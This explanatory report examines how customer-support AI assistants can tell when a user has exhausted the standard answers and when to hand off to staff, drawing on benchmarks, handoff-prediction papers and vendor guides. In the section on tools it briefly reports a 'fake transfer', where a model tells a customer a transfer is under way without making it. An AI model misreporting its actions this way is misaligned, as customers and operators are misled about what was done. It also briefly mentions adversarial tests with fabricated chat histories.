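# When the standard answers have run out: teaching AI assistants to recognise it and bring in a person

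## How deployed assistants answer questions and where people come in

Companies and public bodies increasingly use an AI assistant, a program that runs on a large language model, to answer people who contact them for help. The assistant draws on a stock of approved material and can pass the case to a member of staff when that material runs out. Recognising when this has happened can be hard. In an invented example, a customer tells a broadband company's assistant that the connection drops every evening. The company's help page lists two fixes, restarting the router and resetting it to factory settings, and the customer says in the first message that both have failed. The assistant apologises and suggests restarting the router again instead of passing the case to staff.

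That would be a decent reply to most people who write in about a dropped connection. The broadband company is the assistant's operator, meaning it deploys the assistant and sets its instructions, tools and limits. The restart is a standard answer, a reply or step that the operator has equipped the assistant to give. This customer probably needed an escalation and then a handoff. An escalation is the assistant's decision to pass the case to a person, and a handoff is the transfer itself, including the routing, the wait and the information passed along.

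Customers like this one may be common. Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters*, a post on evaluating AI agents in contact centres, describes people who have searched the FAQ and tried the chatbot before they reach any agent, human or AI. Microsoft sells contact-centre software and doesn't say how many customers do this, and some people surely open the chat first. Still, people who solve their problem with a help page have little reason to write in afterwards.

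### From phone menus to agents that act

Earlier systems, such as interactive voice response (the phone menu where a caller presses 1 for billing), repeated themselves simply because they followed a fixed script. *Beyond IVR* (2026), which introduces a test for support agents, finds such scripts too rigid for complex tasks that depend on company policy. A caller whose problem isn't on the menu can go through it again or look for the key that connects to staff.

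Scripted chatbots applied the same idea to text. *LPar* (2020) describes a platform for building them and distinguishes FAQ bots from goal-oriented bots. An FAQ bot matched a new question to a stored one by converting a large set of question-and-answer pairs into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A goal-oriented bot could take a user through a task, but someone had to model and build the conversation beforehand. Neither could do much with a reply like "I have already tried that" unless a designer had anticipated it.

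With language models, developers no longer had to script each conversation, and access to company systems let the models act as well as talk. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) traces this change through the field's datasets and tests. A 2021 dataset recorded human staff serving human customers and labelled the actions that policy allowed. Newer tests give a language model a written policy and a set of backend functions and have it serve a simulated customer, so its output includes both conversation and changes to the customer's account.

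Companies have been quick to adopt agentic AI, meaning systems that act as well as answer. Salesforce's *State of Service* surveyed 3,075 service professionals in March and April 2026, and 66% said their organisation uses it, up from 39% a year earlier. Salesforce sells such agents, and its figure includes agents that work behind the scenes, sorting cases or finding articles for staff. Customers' habits have changed less. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found no statistically significant change in their use of company-provided chatbots since 2022.

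### What the assistant is made of

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes the basic parts of an agent as a language model, tools and instructions. The language model takes in text and produces text. The instructions are a written brief on tone, scope and procedure that the operator supplies along with the conversation. OpenAI advises operators to draft them from existing support scripts and policy documents, and notes that in customer service one routine can correspond roughly to one help article.

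That advice is sensible, but it also suggests how the broadband reply could come about. Writers of help articles usually assume the reader has tried nothing. A routine based on such an article starts every customer at step one, unless somebody adds a branch for those who have already done it. OpenAI does recommend writing conditional branches for common variations, but these cover only the variations someone has thought of.

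The help articles usually reach the model through retrieval, in which software searches the operator's collection and gives the model the best matches before it replies. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system on a financial platform. The system rewrites the customer's message as a search query and runs three searches at once, one on shared words and two on similar meaning. It merges the results into a list of 50 articles, and a second model scores each article against the query and reorders the list. The language model then picks from the top. On 309 past queries, the right article was among the 50 about 97% of the time, but it came first in the reordered list only 56% of the time. Letting the language model choose raised the share of correct picks to 81%.

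Search of this kind matches topics. A message saying that a restart did not help closely matches the article on restarting, so retrieval alone would probably rank the failed fix highly. A later step has to take account of the words "did not help".

Tools are functions that the model can call. The model writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back as text. The model can make several calls before the customer sees a reply. Some tools look things up, such as an order or an account status, and others change things. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants in a simulated bank with 698 help and policy documents, 14 tools available from the start and 51 more that the assistant can use only after finding them in the documents. An average task needs between nine and ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks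 the assistant to freeze a card, but the bank's policy for that card, together with its transaction history, requires the assistant to cancel it instead.

Wu and colleagues control more tightly how account information reaches the model. Their software reads the permitted account fields, checks them against business rules and gives the model any matching rules alongside the help articles. After launch, reviewers assessed 1,508 sessions on the new system and the same number on an older system that only retrieved articles. They judged 89.52% of the new system's sessions correct, against 79.00% of the older system's. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points and were not randomly assigned, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups.

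An assistant transfers a customer to a person by calling a tool, as it does for other tasks. In Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent*, a developer's guide from a communications software company, the model calls the transfer tool and gives a reason in words. The tool then sends identifiers for the conversation and the customer's profile, along with any routing labels the operator has defined, such as department and priority, to the system that finds a member of staff. The transfer happens only if the model calls the tool, so a model can tell a customer that a transfer is under way when it is not. The grading rules in *MemComposer* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, call this a fake transfer. For a transfer to be correct under those rules, the agent must both call the tool and tell the customer about it.

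Under Twilio's sample instructions, the model escalates when the customer asks for a person, two attempts have not resolved the issue, the conversation involves billing disputes or account security, or the customer expresses frustration. Read literally, the two-attempt rule counts only the assistant's attempts, so the count is still zero for the broadband customer, who tried twice before the chat opened.

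### The four moves

At each turn the assistant can answer or act, ask a clarifying question, decline, or escalate to a person. Answering and acting are grouped together because in both the assistant tries to resolve the request itself, for example by quoting an article or issuing a refund.

A clarifying question is worth asking when the reply could change what the assistant does next. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this rule to an agent that keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean. At each turn, the agent estimates how much better its final answer would be if it asked first, weighs that gain against the downside of asking, and then either asks or answers. It has a strict limit on the number of questions. For the broadband customer, it might be worth asking whether the connection also drops over a cable, but asking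 whether they have restarted the router would gain nothing, since they have already said they have.

Assistants also make mistakes by asking too few questions. Shi and colleagues classed about 23% of the failures in their simulated bank as inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. One customer asked which account paid the highest referral bonus without naming a type of account, and many of the models, which date from late 2025, assumed the customer meant credit cards.

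An assistant can decline a request that the operator does not allow, such as one for another customer's details. As a rough test, it can decline if a member of staff would also have to refuse, but the case should go to staff if they could grant the request. Wu and colleagues' software makes this separation by handling inputs that policy forbids before it searches for articles. The main decision is then between answering, clarifying and handing off.

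OpenAI names two main triggers for bringing in a person. One is repeated failure, as when the agent still cannot tell what the customer wants after several tries. The other is a high-risk action, such as issuing a large refund or cancelling an order. Only repeated failure involves running out of answers, because an assistant may be able to issue a large refund that the operator still wants a person to check.

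Operators divide the escalation decision between model and code in different ways. In Twilio's example, the model decides, guided by its instructions. In the system of Wu and colleagues, the model can propose a handoff, but fixed code decides whether it happens by tracking clarifying questions and requests for a person. Such code behaves the same way every time and leaves a record, but it responds only to what its developers chose to track. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) use both models and code. Their method converts a written policy into a program that asks small models narrow questions and combines the answers using explicit rules. Escalation is one of their four test tasks, with 371 examples, and they identify its core challenge as putting together evidence from several turns. For example, by the fourth or fifth message of a chat, a check on the latest message alone will miss the customer's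 opening remark that two fixes have failed.

In a later release on the same customer survey, Gartner (2026) reported that 87% of respondents consider it essential that companies using generative AI in service offer a way to reach a person. Among the organisations with customer-facing AI in the Salesforce survey, 77% said they let customers ask for a person at any point.

### Terms for measuring and training

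To choose well between another answer and a handoff to a person, an assistant needs some estimate of whether the answer will work. Calibration is the match between such estimates and what happens. If a system gives each of 100 replies an 80% chance of being right and about 80 of them are, it is well calibrated at that level. A perfectly calibrated system can still be unable to tell its good replies from its bad ones, for example if it gives every reply a 60% chance and is right 60% of the time. Gartner advises companies to let AI attempt a resolution only when confidence is high. The protection this gives depends on calibration, because an overconfident assistant will attempt some cases it should hand off.

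Precision and recall measure two ways of getting escalation wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations need a person, and that the assistant transfers 120, including 90 of those 100. Recall is the share of cases needing a person that reach one, here 90%, and the ten that don't are missed escalations. Precision is the share of transferred cases that needed a person, here 90 of 120, or 75%, and the other 30 are unnecessary escalations. An assistant that transferred everybody would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, so neither number means much alone. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for an agent that questions distressed customers and routes their cases. Recall takes more work to check in live service, because somebody has to read conversations that ended without a transfer to find the ones that should have had one.

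Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that already has general training and trains it further on examples that pair an input with the desired output. To fine-tune the model that reorders their search results, Wu and colleagues gave it 492 customer queries, each with the right article and seven plausible wrong ones, along with scores from a teacher model. In a very small test on 37 held-back queries, the right article came first 76% of the time, up from 57%.

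In reinforcement learning, a model tries something without a correct output to copy, a reward scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Shi and colleagues' simulated bank uses a score for testing that could also serve as a reward. It is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the bank's database ends up in the correct state, not on how long the customer had to wait or how often they had to repeat themselves. Training a model on this score would give it no direct incentive to reduce either.

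Preference training is a closely related method in which developers show the model two possible responses to the same situation and mark one as better. Wu and colleagues trained their decision model on 117 such pairs drawn from its past mistakes, and the share of test sessions in which every turn was correct rose from 86.5% to 90.5%. All 117 pairs concerned the choice of article or the choice between an article and a clarifying question, so none taught the model when to hand a customer to a person. The team left that decision mainly to fixed policy and the state of the conversation.

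## What it means to have exhausted the standard answers

A user has exhausted the standard answers when no answer relevant to their problem remains open. An answer is closed if the user has properly tried it, if it does not apply to their situation, or if something prevents anyone from carrying it out. An assistant can check by listing the relevant answers and looking for one of these reasons to close each. If even one answer is still open, the user has not exhausted them, however long the conversation has lasted.

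"Properly tried" means that the user followed the step as written, on the right device or account, and saw that the problem remained. The order of steps can matter too. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), which tests agents with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers, the telecom policy requires a customer to restart their phone after the agent lifts a suspension on the line. An earlier restart wouldn't count, because the line was still suspended.

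Users rarely realise on their own that an answer does not apply. In *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues asked 28 people in the Netherlands to follow government security advice to change the default password and check for updates on three household devices each. The researchers could not find a default password of the kind described on any of the devices, and they warned participants that some settings might not apply. Across 168 sessions, nobody concluded that the advice did not fit the device. People treated the task as unfinished and kept looking. An assistant therefore probably has to make this judgement for them, using what the operator knows about its products.

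Other answers apply to the problem, but the user can't carry them out. *Am I Infected?* (2025) surveyed users of a service that checks home devices for malware and security flaws. Among users whose fix the service could not confirm, eight said they didn't know how to take the measures or found them technically difficult, and one said that replacing the device would be a financial burden. A simpler explanation might help those eight, so an assistant should offer one before it treats the step as impossible.

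Counting attempts is easier than checking answers, but an agent can reach its limit on attempts while a standard answer is still open. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes an agent that had stored a lesson from earlier cases to transfer the customer after three distinct attempts that depend on the same user action. A customer who found the instructions too technical asked it which buttons to press to check data roaming. The agent considered guiding them through one simple action, then counted more than three attempts and decided to transfer. Its note to staff said the customer still needed help turning on data roaming, so the agent had not exhausted that answer.

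Whether the standard answers are exhausted also depends on what the particular assistant can do. The *τ²-Bench* policies allow a transfer only when a request "cannot be handled within the scope of your actions". In telecom, the assistant may lift a suspension once the customer has paid their overdue bills, but not if the line's contract has ended. It therefore runs out of answers quickly when the contract has expired. If the operator added a tool for renewing contracts, the standard answers to the same problem would no longer be exhausted.

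A poor search can make it seem that a user has exhausted the standard answers when they haven't. In one trial on the financial platform described earlier, Wu and colleagues showed the model ten candidate articles instead of 20, and its share of correct picks fell by about two percentage points. For a few customers, the right article existed but was too far down the list. When a case reaches staff on that platform, they see the longer list and can mark whether the search ranked the right article too low or nothing on the list covers the question.

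### Three routes to exhaustion

Users may have already tried fixes that didn't come from the operator's help pages. Gartner found that, in their most recent service interaction, customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot. Some of them have presumably tried fixes that the operator would never have suggested. The operator usually has no record of these attempts, so the assistant relies on the user's account. It has to record each step the user reports and keep track of them throughout the conversation, because it can't tell from "I've tried everything" whether the user tried the factory reset.

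The assistant has better evidence about attempts that fail during the conversation, because it has the transcript and the results of its own tool calls, but it can still misread them. In *τ²-Bench*, one simulated customer's phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. Turning off airplane mode is half of the repair, but it seems to have failed because the signal doesn't return. Reseating the card then restores the connection, so an assistant that transferred the customer after the first step would have done so too early.

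This route needs memory that lasts the whole conversation. In Wu and colleagues' system, software trims the history to a set number of turns and characters before the model reads it, and a change of topic resets the system's state. The reset keeps details of one problem from carrying over into another, but it could cause trouble for a customer who asks about a bill halfway through and then returns to the original fault, unless the system stores failed steps separately for each problem.

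Attempts can also be spread over several contacts. A customer might restart the router on Monday, reset it on Wednesday and replace a cable on Friday, in three separate chats that each look like a first attempt. To recognise this, an assistant needs lasting records that link the chats to one person and one problem and include each step and its result. That link can easily break. One respondent in *Am I Infected?* had fixed the problem and confirmed it with a second check, but used a different email address for that check, so the service still listed the fix as unconfirmed.

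### Conditions that resemble exhaustion

An unclear request can make it look as if the standard answers have run out, because nothing the assistant offers seems to help. If a customer says only that the internet is "bad", the assistant can't yet tell which answers are relevant, so it should ask a clarifying question.

The definition has to cover only problems that the operator has taken on. Otherwise, the standard answers would count as exhausted whenever a broadband customer wanted help with a tax return, simply because the assistant has none for that topic. The assistant should tell this customer that it doesn't deal with tax and, if it can, suggest who does.

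Sometimes the user has received a correct answer and dislikes it. A customer whose bill rose because a discount ended may ask the same question three times, but the answer won't change. The assistant should explain the reason clearly and mention the complaints process if there is one.

When the assistant can't grant a request, it needs the operator's written policy to know whether staff would have to refuse too. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* says that "even a human agent" cannot change the number of passengers on a booking, so the assistant should decline. But if a customer wants to cancel a trip after flying part of it, the policy requires a transfer to a human agent.

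An assistant can learn little from a customer's frustration about which answers remain open. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different Wu from the financial platform's) describes a simulated customer who demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent declines, as policy requires. The customer asks whether it is calling them a liar and demands a supervisor, and the agent transfers them. The researchers call this a surrender and an unhelpful transfer, which it was under the test's rules, since a person would presumably have to refuse as well. When a customer is merely angry, the assistant should acknowledge the anger briefly and carry on with the next open answer. Signs of vulnerability need a different response. The bank agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* responds to them by ending the automated chat and guiding the customer to another channel, such as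 a direct line to a specialist team.

But the airline customer had also asked for a supervisor, and many real operators would treat that as reason enough for a transfer, whether or not the standard answers had run out. Where the operator lets customers ask for a person at any point, the assistant should transfer them without requiring them to try anything first. It can still warn the airline customer, before they wait, that staff are unlikely to decide differently.

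### Hard cases

Under the definition, an answer is still open if the user did the step wrongly, even if they sincerely believe they did it, because they haven't properly tried it. Such mistakes can be hard to spot from a short report. In 19 of the sessions run by van Harten and colleagues, people reached an update for the phone app that controls the device and concluded that they had dealt with the device itself. Other mistakes are obvious once the user gives details. A respondent in *Am I Infected?* reported trying to get rid of malware by changing the name of the Wi-Fi network, which cannot work.

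Someone might also claim to have tried everything in order to skip the queue, and the assistant may have no way of knowing that they haven't. Records can help, for example if the company's equipment shows that a router the customer claims to have restarted has been running for 40 days. In adversarial tests, the bank agent reliably rejected fabricated conversation histories, but that only protects the chat record and can't show what a customer did at home. If nothing contradicts the claim, the assistant should generally accept it. Most of the customers it doubted would be honest, and a company that lets people ask for staff at any point gives them little reason to lie.

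A problem may need an exception that only staff can grant. Suppose a bereaved customer asks the company to waive a late fee, and the help article states that late fees are final. If staff have discretion over such fees, the standard answers are exhausted from the first message, because none of them can give the customer what they need. An assistant could easily miss this and assume from the article that a person would also refuse. It can know whether an exception is possible only if the operator has written down what staff may do, and help articles for customers will often leave that out. When the assistant doesn't know whether staff can make an exception, it should escalate.

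Two standard answers can contradict each other. One article might recommend a factory reset for dropped connections while another warns that resetting this model erases settings the customer can't restore. Strictly, both answers are still available. The assistant should first check whether one is newer or more specific. *τ²-Bench* has a mild example of such a conflict. Its telecom policy requires agents to try every possible fix before a transfer, but also to escalate when the SIM card is locked. It makes sense to follow the more specific rule, since none of the other fixes unlocks a card. If the router articles still conflict after this check, the assistant cannot safely carry out the reset and should pass the case to a person, noting the contradiction.

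The case of the calm expert with a rare problem is simpler in principle. A network engineer writes, politely and in a single message, that a fault appears only on one type of encrypted connection and persists with two different routers. The engineer isn't angry, and the assistant hasn't yet tried and failed to help. If no article covers the fault, the standard answers are already exhausted, and the assistant should hand the engineer over to staff and pass on the full message. An assistant that waits for repeated failures or angry words will put the engineer through the basic steps first.

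### How far to trust a report of earlier attempts

The results of van Harten and colleagues give some reason to doubt people's reports that they have followed advice. Participants concluded in 105 sessions that they had applied the advice, but they had reached the right setting in only 35. All 35 were among the 54 claims about updates, so about 65% of those claims were right. The 51 password claims were all wrong, but they are weak evidence of people's reliability, because the researchers had found no password on any device that matched the advice. The update figure is the fairer guide, though it may be too pessimistic for a router restart, which is simpler than finding the update status of a smart plug.

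People were much more reliable when they concluded that they had not applied the advice. They were right in all 57 of those sessions. An assistant can therefore usually believe a user who says "I couldn't find the setting" and ask checking questions only when a user says "I've done that".

A user's confidence also doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe. Half of the participants blamed themselves for their difficulties, and 11 of those 14 reached the correct update setting at least once, compared with 10 of the 14 who didn't blame themselves.

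These errors are a reason to verify one step before escalating. If the customer made a simple mistake, a short check could save them a wait for staff. Such checks are also normal practice. The support habits in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which turns records of expert work into programs, include confirming the reported problem before attempting fixes and running checks on the customer's side before changing the account.

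These checks burden users, however. Gartner (2026) found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. The US consumer finance regulator's review of banking chatbots (CFPB, 2023) listed wasted time and feeling stuck among the harms, and found them especially pronounced when people could not get support tailored to their problem. eMarketer's *AI customer service resolves issues but fails to build brand loyalty*, drawing on a software vendor's survey, reports that customers resent having to repeat information. Repeating an instruction also implies that the customer did it wrong, which is unkind to people who already suspect they did.

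Asking users whether they are sure doesn't work well either. In *Blow the dust out of the connector*, a post about telephone support, Windows developer Raymond Chen (2004) explains that people who hear "Are you sure it's plugged in correctly?" take offence and say yes without looking. He suggests asking them to unplug the cable, blow out the dust and plug it back in, so that they check the connection without having to admit a mistake. But the dust is a pretext, and an assistant shouldn't invent technical reasons to manage its users. Chen also suggests asking people to turn the device off and on instead of asking whether it is on. That needs no pretext, but it would mean another restart for the broadband customer.

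A workable middle course is to ask what happened when the user tried the step. This takes one message, and the reply gives more evidence than a yes or no would. It may also help people notice their own mistakes. In the closing interview with van Harten and colleagues, one participant realised that they had updated only the printer's app, not the printer.

The assistant should ask about the step that people most often get wrong. For the broadband customer, that is probably the factory reset, which is easy to confuse with a restart. The assistant could ask whether the network name went back to the one printed on the router's label. If it did, the reset probably worked, and the assistant can count it as tried. If the customer pressed the button for a second and nothing changed, the reset still needs to be tried properly, and the assistant can explain how long to hold the button. If the customer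 can't remember, the assistant should accept their report and tell staff that the reset is unconfirmed.

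## Detecting exhaustion from the conversation

An assistant has to judge from indirect evidence whether the standard answers have run out: the user's messages, its own replies, the results of its searches and tool calls, and any record of earlier contacts. Most of this evidence shows only that the last answer failed, so another one might still work.

### Signals from the user

The clearest signal is the user saying what they have already tried. They may do this in their first message, as the broadband customer does. But some users don't think to mention their attempts, and users sometimes list steps they never properly carried out.

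An assistant can also miss the statement because part of the system never receives it. When Wu and colleagues tested the system on the financial platform, their software joined all of a customer's messages into one search query, but the model that chose between the articles received only the last message as its query. That model might pick the restart article because it didn't have the opening message that rules it out.

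A rephrased question suggests that the last answer didn't help, even if the user never complains. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on training models from real chats, gives two examples of what it classes as re-attempts without feedback. One user asked for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, got a list, and sent the same request again with the word "Best" added. Another user, after getting two lists of summer camp themes, wrote "give me 20 more". The second user may have been happy with the first 40. In customer support, a repeated question can also mean that the assistant misunderstood it and may not have tried the right help article yet.

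### Signals from the assistant's own record

If an assistant is about to send a fix it has already sent, it has probably run out of better ones. Software can check for this by comparing each draft with the earlier replies. But some repetition is legitimate. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, penalises an agent for repeating an instruction after the user has moved on. It allows an agent to explain a policy again to a user who disputes it, as long as the wording isn't identical. A check on replies also misses the broadband case, because the assistant is suggesting a router restart for the first time in that chat.

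If the search keeps returning the same article after the customer adds new details, the collection may hold little else on the subject. An empty result would be stronger evidence, but systems that search by similar meaning rarely give one, because they return the nearest articles however poor the match. The operator has to set a minimum score below which the assistant treats the result as empty. Wu and colleagues report high hit rates for their search, but every query behind those rates had a right article. The rates therefore don't help with setting a minimum score or show whether the system would detect a missing article.

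A failed tool call can rule out an answer permanently, for example when the billing system rejects a refund because the deadline has passed. Other failures can be fixed by the agent. In the data-roaming case from *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, the agent's attempt to transfer the customer returned an error because the request was in the wrong format, so the agent only needed to rewrite it. To tell such failures apart, the assistant needs to know why the call failed. Escalation rules in Fin, Intercom's support assistant, can't use an error code directly. According to Perrott, in *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, the operator's system has to return the status as a separate field, which a rule can then use. Tool results also don't show when a fix ran successfully but didn't solve the problem, such as a line reset after which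 the connection still drops.

A user's earlier contacts can show that the standard answers have run out before the user types anything. A third chat in a week about the same fault is good evidence that the easy fixes have failed. Fin's rules can use customer data stored by the operator, so an operator could presumably add a count of recent contacts, though the count alone wouldn't show which answers have been ruled out.

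### Whether language models use what came earlier

This evidence helps only if the model acts on it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on complete instructions, such as a word problem about building snowballs, that they had split into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The models averaged about 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces. They tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then keep relying on it after new information had made it wrong. With split instructions, their best runs were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew a lot, so the models could often do the task but did it unreliably.

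The tasks included writing code and database queries, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a support chat today. The cause is also disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability, and they report a method that reduces the drop significantly. Under either explanation, a support assistant faces a similar danger. If it decides in its first reply that the Wi-Fi is at fault, it may keep suggesting Wi-Fi fixes after the customer has said that the connection also drops over a cable.

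Repeating rejected advice is a more specific failure, and the best evidence on it comes from outside customer service. Chen, Chen and Vong (2026), in *Visible but Not Avoided*, gave three open models a menu of 40 changes to a program that operates phone screens. In each of 30 rounds, a model picked a change, software tested it, and the result was added to a history the model could read. In an earlier test, each model saw a history made up mostly of failed changes it hadn't chosen. Two models never picked a failed change from that history, and the third rarely did. In the full runs, where the failures were their own earlier picks, all three picked them again, and repeats took up 28% to 63% of the valid rounds.

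This seems to happen because each model kept its original preferences. When the researchers deleted the history, the models still favoured the changes that had failed. This matters for support because a model is probably most inclined to suggest restarting the router. A test that tells an assistant about some arbitrary failed fix could therefore overstate how well it avoids failed advice.

A sentence stating that the listed changes had been tried and rejected, or were already in use, lowered the repeat rate by 16 percentage points compared with a neutral list of the same items. Adding "Do not propose any of them" lowered it by about five more points, but this further drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

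Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested much smaller models and found that an instruction of this kind did not help them. When the models had four possible tool calls, their chance of choosing a particular wrong one rose from 6% to 54% after the history showed that it had failed. Most of the increase came from having the text of the call in the history, where the model could copy it. Deleting the failed call was even worse, because the model then faced the same situation in which it had made the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. *Less Is More* (2026) reports a similar problem in a mobile app, where a small model often offered a rejected word again. The app now lists rejected words in the prompt.

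Gumaan's largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and the best assistants of late 2026 run on far more capable models, which probably repeat themselves less. Still, an operator can, with very little effort, have the software list the failed fixes in every prompt, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this is more reliable than having the model find them in the transcript.

### Machine-human chatting handoff

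Before large language models were widely used in support chats, researchers had turned several of these signals into a prediction task. *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) introduced machine-human chatting handoff, in which a model labels each message as normal or transferable. A transferable message is one at which the chatbot should pass the conversation to a person.

To train and test such models, five experts labelled 7,500 conversations from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, 3,500 about clothing and 4,000 about makeup. They marked a message as transferable when the customer asked for a person, got an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and sometimes when either side repeated itself. These labels cover more than exhaustion, since a chatbot that has given one unsatisfactory answer may still have a better one. The conversations are also unusual in that about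 93% of them contain at least one transferable message, so the results are little help in estimating how often a model would interrupt chats that were going well.

The model in *Time to Transfer* describes each message by its meaning, its length, how rare its words are and a score for emotion. It also compares the message with every earlier one to detect repetition. It combines all this with the course of the conversation to estimate the probability that the message is transferable. The researchers evaluated the model mainly by F1, a combination of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. The model scored 67% on clothing and 69% on makeup, while the best existing method scored 62% on each. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 67% would mean that a third of the model's flags were wrong and that it missed a third of the messages it should have flagged.

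F1 counts a transfer one message early as a complete mistake, which seems harsh, so the researchers devised a second score, Golden Transfer within Tolerance. A flag d messages from the nearest labelled message scores exp(−d²/2T²), where T is the tolerance. A flag one message early scores 0.61 at a tolerance of one, 0.88 at two and 0.95 at three. The score for a conversation is the average over all the model's flags. If the conversation has no transferable messages, the score is 1 if the model flags nothing and 0 otherwise.

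A further setting, λ, lets an operator penalise early or late transfers more heavily. With λ at 0.5 and a tolerance of one, a flag one message early scores 0.72 and a flag one message late scores 0.37. The published results use λ = 0, which treats early and late transfers alike, so they don't reflect the harm of keeping a user waiting after the standard answers have run out.

The score is also lenient towards a model that waits too long, because it compares each flag with the nearest label and doesn't count labels the model missed. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks about a promotion and the chatbot replies with a long list of sales rules. Two messages later, the customer says they don't understand how to place an order. Three messages after that, they ask "Is any human here?" The experts marked all three points as transferable. A model that flagged only the last would get a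 perfect score here, even though the customer had already asked for a human by then.

In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained one model to predict both the transferable messages and the customer's final satisfaction rating. On two further Taobao datasets, with 13,540 rated conversations in all, F1 rose from 67% for the 2020 model to 69% on clothes, and from 61% to 66% on makeup. Conversations with transferable messages late in the exchange tended to get lower ratings. This fits the idea that late handoffs annoy people but doesn't establish it. The labels show where annotators thought a handoff was due, and a hard problem could produce both late trouble and a low rating.

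The next version, described in *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (Zhong, Qin and colleagues, 2022), added a training penalty for predicted transfers to account for staff time. The paper also reports the share of a model's errors that were needless transfers. Adding the penalty to the 2020 model cut that share from 59% to 53% on the clothing chats, while F1 barely changed. But the share can also fall because the model misses more people who need a transfer. Together with the F1 scores, these figures imply that precision rose from about 64% to 66% and recall fell from about 72% to 69%. The penalty therefore seems to have saved staff time partly by leaving more customers with the chatbot, and it does not account for customers' time.

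### Anger as a trigger

Many systems treat anger as a reason to transfer. Fin may do so by default when it detects strong frustration. Zhong and colleagues included a running estimate of the customer's mood in their prediction, weighted towards recent messages. A negative mood raised the predicted need for a transfer and a positive one lowered it. Without the cost penalty, including mood raised F1 from 64% to 68% on one dataset and slightly lowered it on the other. It also makes a customer who stays friendly while nothing works less likely to reach a person.

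Anger also tends to appear after the assistant should have acted, so a trigger that depends on it often fires too late. In an example from the 2021 paper, a customer says their skin is dull and asks for a product recommendation. The chatbot replies that whatever suits them is best and that they can order something and return it within seven days. The customer complains, then threatens not to buy anything. The 2020 model flagged only the two angry messages, whereas the 2021 model also flagged the useless reply that caused them.

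*Time to Transfer* allows a rough comparison between emotion and repetition, because it removed parts of its model in turn and retrained it. Removing the emotion score lowered F1 by about one point on clothing and four on makeup. Removing the comparison between messages, which captures repetition, lowered it by three to four points on clothing and five to six on makeup. On the timing score at its strictest tolerance, the two mattered about equally on clothing. Emotion was somewhat informative, but repetition was generally more so, even on labels that count negative emotion as a reason to transfer.

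Frustration is also hard to judge consistently. *Helping Customers in Distress* describes how NatWest, a British bank, tested an agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments, using simulated customers built from transcripts of real phone calls. Bank experts and a language model then answered yes-or-no questions about the agent's conversations. The experts and the model agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and on whether a conversation might frustrate the customer, when coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Openly furious messages are easier to spot, so the 60% figure applies mainly to milder cases, where an early warning would be most useful.

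The same agent's precision and recall for handoffs were both above 90%, but NatWest measured them with a set of trigger phrases for other situations, such as a customer who shows signs of vulnerability or wants to end the chat. Those situations usually show in the customer's words. A customer can run out of standard answers without saying anything that indicates it, so an operator can't use the bank's result to judge how well a similar agent would detect exhaustion.

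An operator can still choose to transfer angry customers, but it shouldn't count the absence of anger as evidence that the assistant is helping.

### Rules and counters

A rule such as "escalate after two failed attempts" doesn't depend on the customer's mood, and it limits how long anyone can be stuck. But it doesn't count anything the customer tried before the chat, and the operator has to decide what an attempt is, such as whether two replies about the same restart count as one attempt or two.

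By default, Fin instead counts repetitions, offering a person when a customer repeats themselves across three turns. Perrott suggests that operators who want a quicker response can have Fin make the offer when a customer asks the same question twice. Another suggested instruction is to escalate at once when a customer says "That didn't help". That would spare customers a wait when the standard answers have run out, but it would also transfer those whose first fix failed and whose second would have worked. Perrott warns that broad instructions like this raise the number of escalations, and that most customers accept an offer of a person even when Fin could have solved the problem. Intercom has a commercial interest in Fin handling more conversations itself, but the warning is plausible.

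An operator can leave the counting to the language model or give it to a program outside the model. The program is safer in a long chat, because the early messages may no longer be in the model's context. In Wu and colleagues' system, the fixed code that governs handoffs does the counting. After each turn, it updates its counts of clarifying questions and requests for a person, using the previous counts, the model's suggested route, the action taken and the current topic.

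*Evidence-in-the-Loop* doesn't show how well this works. Its experiments test how the system finds articles, ranks them and chooses between answering and clarifying. The best combination got every turn right in 92.5% of 200 test sessions. Some of those sessions called for a handoff, but Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for them. If there were only a few, the system could have handled most of them badly and still scored well. Wu and colleagues describe the thresholds as configuration rather than findings, and say they haven't yet fully labelled the data needed to measure all of the system's actions.

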